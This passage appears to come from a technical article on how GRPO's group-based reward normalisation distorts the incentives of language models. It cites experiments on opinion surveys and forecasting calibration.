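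If instead each response has its own independent 70% chance of being right, about 70% of the answers in a large group will be right. The standard deviation then hardly depends on luck, and dividing by it mostly just rescales the update. The distortion should therefore be worst on questions where the model repeats the same answer, including questions where it is consistently wrong. The forecasting experiments can't test this, because all the responses in a group were about the same event.

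Even subtracting the mean can distort the incentive if a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group. Gao and colleagues prove that GRPO then penalizes a response for raising the others' rewards, because doing so raises the mean subtracted from its own reward. In their example closest to forecasting, a model has to give survey answers in the same proportions as people do. The reward is higher for popular answers, minus a penalty when other responses in the group give the same answer.

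In a group of two, both responses receive that penalty or neither does, so it cancels when the program subtracts the mean, leaving only popularity. If 70% of people choose answer A and 30% choose B, the model learns to answer A every time. With groups of eight, it answers A about 97% of the time, and even with very large groups it does so about 90% of the time.

Gao and colleagues confirmed the effect by training a model with nine billion parameters on international opinion surveys. With responses in groups of two, the squared error between the model's answers and people's rose from 0.20 to 0.49. It fell to 0.08 when they credited each response with its effect on the whole group's reward.

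These results concern how often a model gives each answer, not the probability it writes down. An ordinary scoring rule scores each response on its own stated confidence and outcome, so subtracting the mean remains harmless. The problem would return if a developer rewarded a low ECE across the group, because each stated confidence would then affect the other responses' rewards.
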